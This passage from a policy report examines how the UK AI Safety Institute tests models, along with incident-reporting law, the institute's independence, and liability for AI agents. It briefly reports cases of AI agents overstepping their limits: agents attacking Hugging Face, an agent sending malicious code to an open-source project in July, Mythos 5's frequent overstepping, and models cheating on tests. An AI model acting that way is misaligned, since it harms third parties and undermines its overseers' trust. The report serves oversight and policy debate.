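| *Guardrails for growth*, November 2026 | AISI's experience of voluntary access | None |
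| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | The directors' letter | None, as countries have yet to agree it |
| Cabinet committee on AI, November 2026 | The directors' letter, in part | Coordinates ministers, with no power over companies |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No agent results in the November announcement | Will be binding once it becomes law |

The bill is the only item on the list that would bind companies, and it mainly protects the targets of attacks. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for breaking the rules. Government services are not yet included, though ministers have promised an amendment committing them to review the exclusion.

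The bill would probably not have applied to AISI's July incident. The main target was an open-source software project, which isn't an essential service, and the government's description of the bill doesn't mention AI developers as such. A hospital would have to report an attack by an agent, but the agent's developer might not have to.

Reporting laws elsewhere have also left gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes what happened after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under their law. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. A British reporting law would therefore need to set a threshold low enough to cover such incidents and give someone the power to investigate them.

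### Voluntary access or legal powers

Supporters of voluntary access argue that companies share more with a partner than with an inspector. A company that could be fined for a weakness might let its lawyers decide what to hand over. AISI has received unreleased models and unpublished details of safeguards voluntarily, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Voluntary arrangements can also change within weeks, while a law written around one generation of models may not suit the next.

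Relying on developers' goodwill has failed several times, however. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, and the White House then asked for a wider delay.

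The White House request shows that voluntary access depends on the American government as well as on the companies, but a British law might not have helped. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company could respond by releasing the model there later than elsewhere, so British officials would get it only after it was in use abroad. Such a condition would be even less effective for open-weight models.

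Legal powers would probably work better for getting information from companies than for getting early access to their models. Britain could require companies that do business there to report incidents, keep records and answer questions about their safety tests. Ministers also worry about the economic cost of regulation. In the June debate in the Lords, the same peer said the UK feared "impeding growth" and argued that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe.

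AISI could remain a technical adviser while a separate regulator, such as the one the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants, holds the powers. This would only partly protect companies' candour, because they would still expect AISI's findings to reach the regulator.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making the institute less dependent on early access to models. AISI could establish its testing software, Inspect, as an industry standard and help define the requirements for British firms that check AI systems. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing bodies, could then approve the firms that meet them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. Private firms would also need access to the models, and those that rely on developers for income would have their own conflict of interest.

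### Named models, publication and independence

AISI's early results were hard to act on because it didn't name the models it tested. Anonymity may encourage companies to take part, since a bad result can't embarrass them, but it also means customers can't use the results to choose a safer product.

The institute has since moved towards its critics' position by naming the models in its 2026 papers on cyber attacks, cheating and the July incident. It still decides what to publish, and it has a good reason to keep the details of dangerous tasks secret.

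Companies can also limit what outside testers publish. Byrne asked Burnham about Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of the company's research. Burnham replied that some people in the industry, including at the leading companies, thought governments needed to intervene. That may be true, but it leaves open who should decide what the public can read.

Concern about independence goes back to the institute's first months. In 2024 a House of Lords committee recommended measures against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", meaning that officials might come to see AI as the companies do. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reports that Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, was also concerned about a potential conflict of interest in letting private companies define the frontier of the technology.

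People also move between government and the AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, including work on AI. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in a September letter and called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She didn't criticise AISI in the letter, but the institute depends on the same small group of companies and specialists.

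The best evidence of AISI's independence is that it publishes results companies would rather keep private. For example, AISI reported misconduct by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in its papers on cheating and the July incident, though it's impossible to tell from these papers whether it held back anything worse.

Burnham's plans could make it harder for AISI to stay independent. The institute would help write the standards, advise companies on how to meet them and test their models. If it recommended a safeguard and then tested it, it would partly be judging its own advice. Using separate teams for advice and testing would reduce the problem but stretch the institute's limited staff.

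### Who answers for an agent's actions

The July incident shows how difficult it could be to assign responsibility. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and it had damaged other people's computers, Anthropic, AISI or both might have been responsible. Anthropic had trained the model, while AISI had given it open internet access and had its safety classifiers switched off. A contract between the two could settle which of them pays, but it would not bind the owners of the damaged computers.

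The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. AISI's findings suggest that this could be both the developer and the organisation using the system, but they don't show how a court should divide liability between the two. Mythos 5 overstepped far more often than other models under similar conditions, so the developer's training matters. The user's precautions also matter, because adding one sentence to the instructions made GPT-6 Astra much less likely to overstep in simulations.

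Courts often ask whether someone could have foreseen the harm. AISI said it had not been clear before July that models with alignment training needed an instruction not to attack people. Now that AISI has published what happened, anyone who gives a similar agent open internet access without that instruction would find it harder to argue that the need for it was unclear.

Ministers also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the first of the ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*. A law might, for example, require extra safeguards once a model can complete cyber tasks of a certain length. But a model's measured time horizon depends on its token budget. One model that AISI tested would fall below a two-hour threshold with a small budget and above it with a large one. The law, or a regulator acting under it, would have to specify the token budget, the success rate and how to count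 attempts to cheat.

Better measurements would make such a threshold more reliable, but they can't determine how much danger the public should accept in return for AI's benefits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it.
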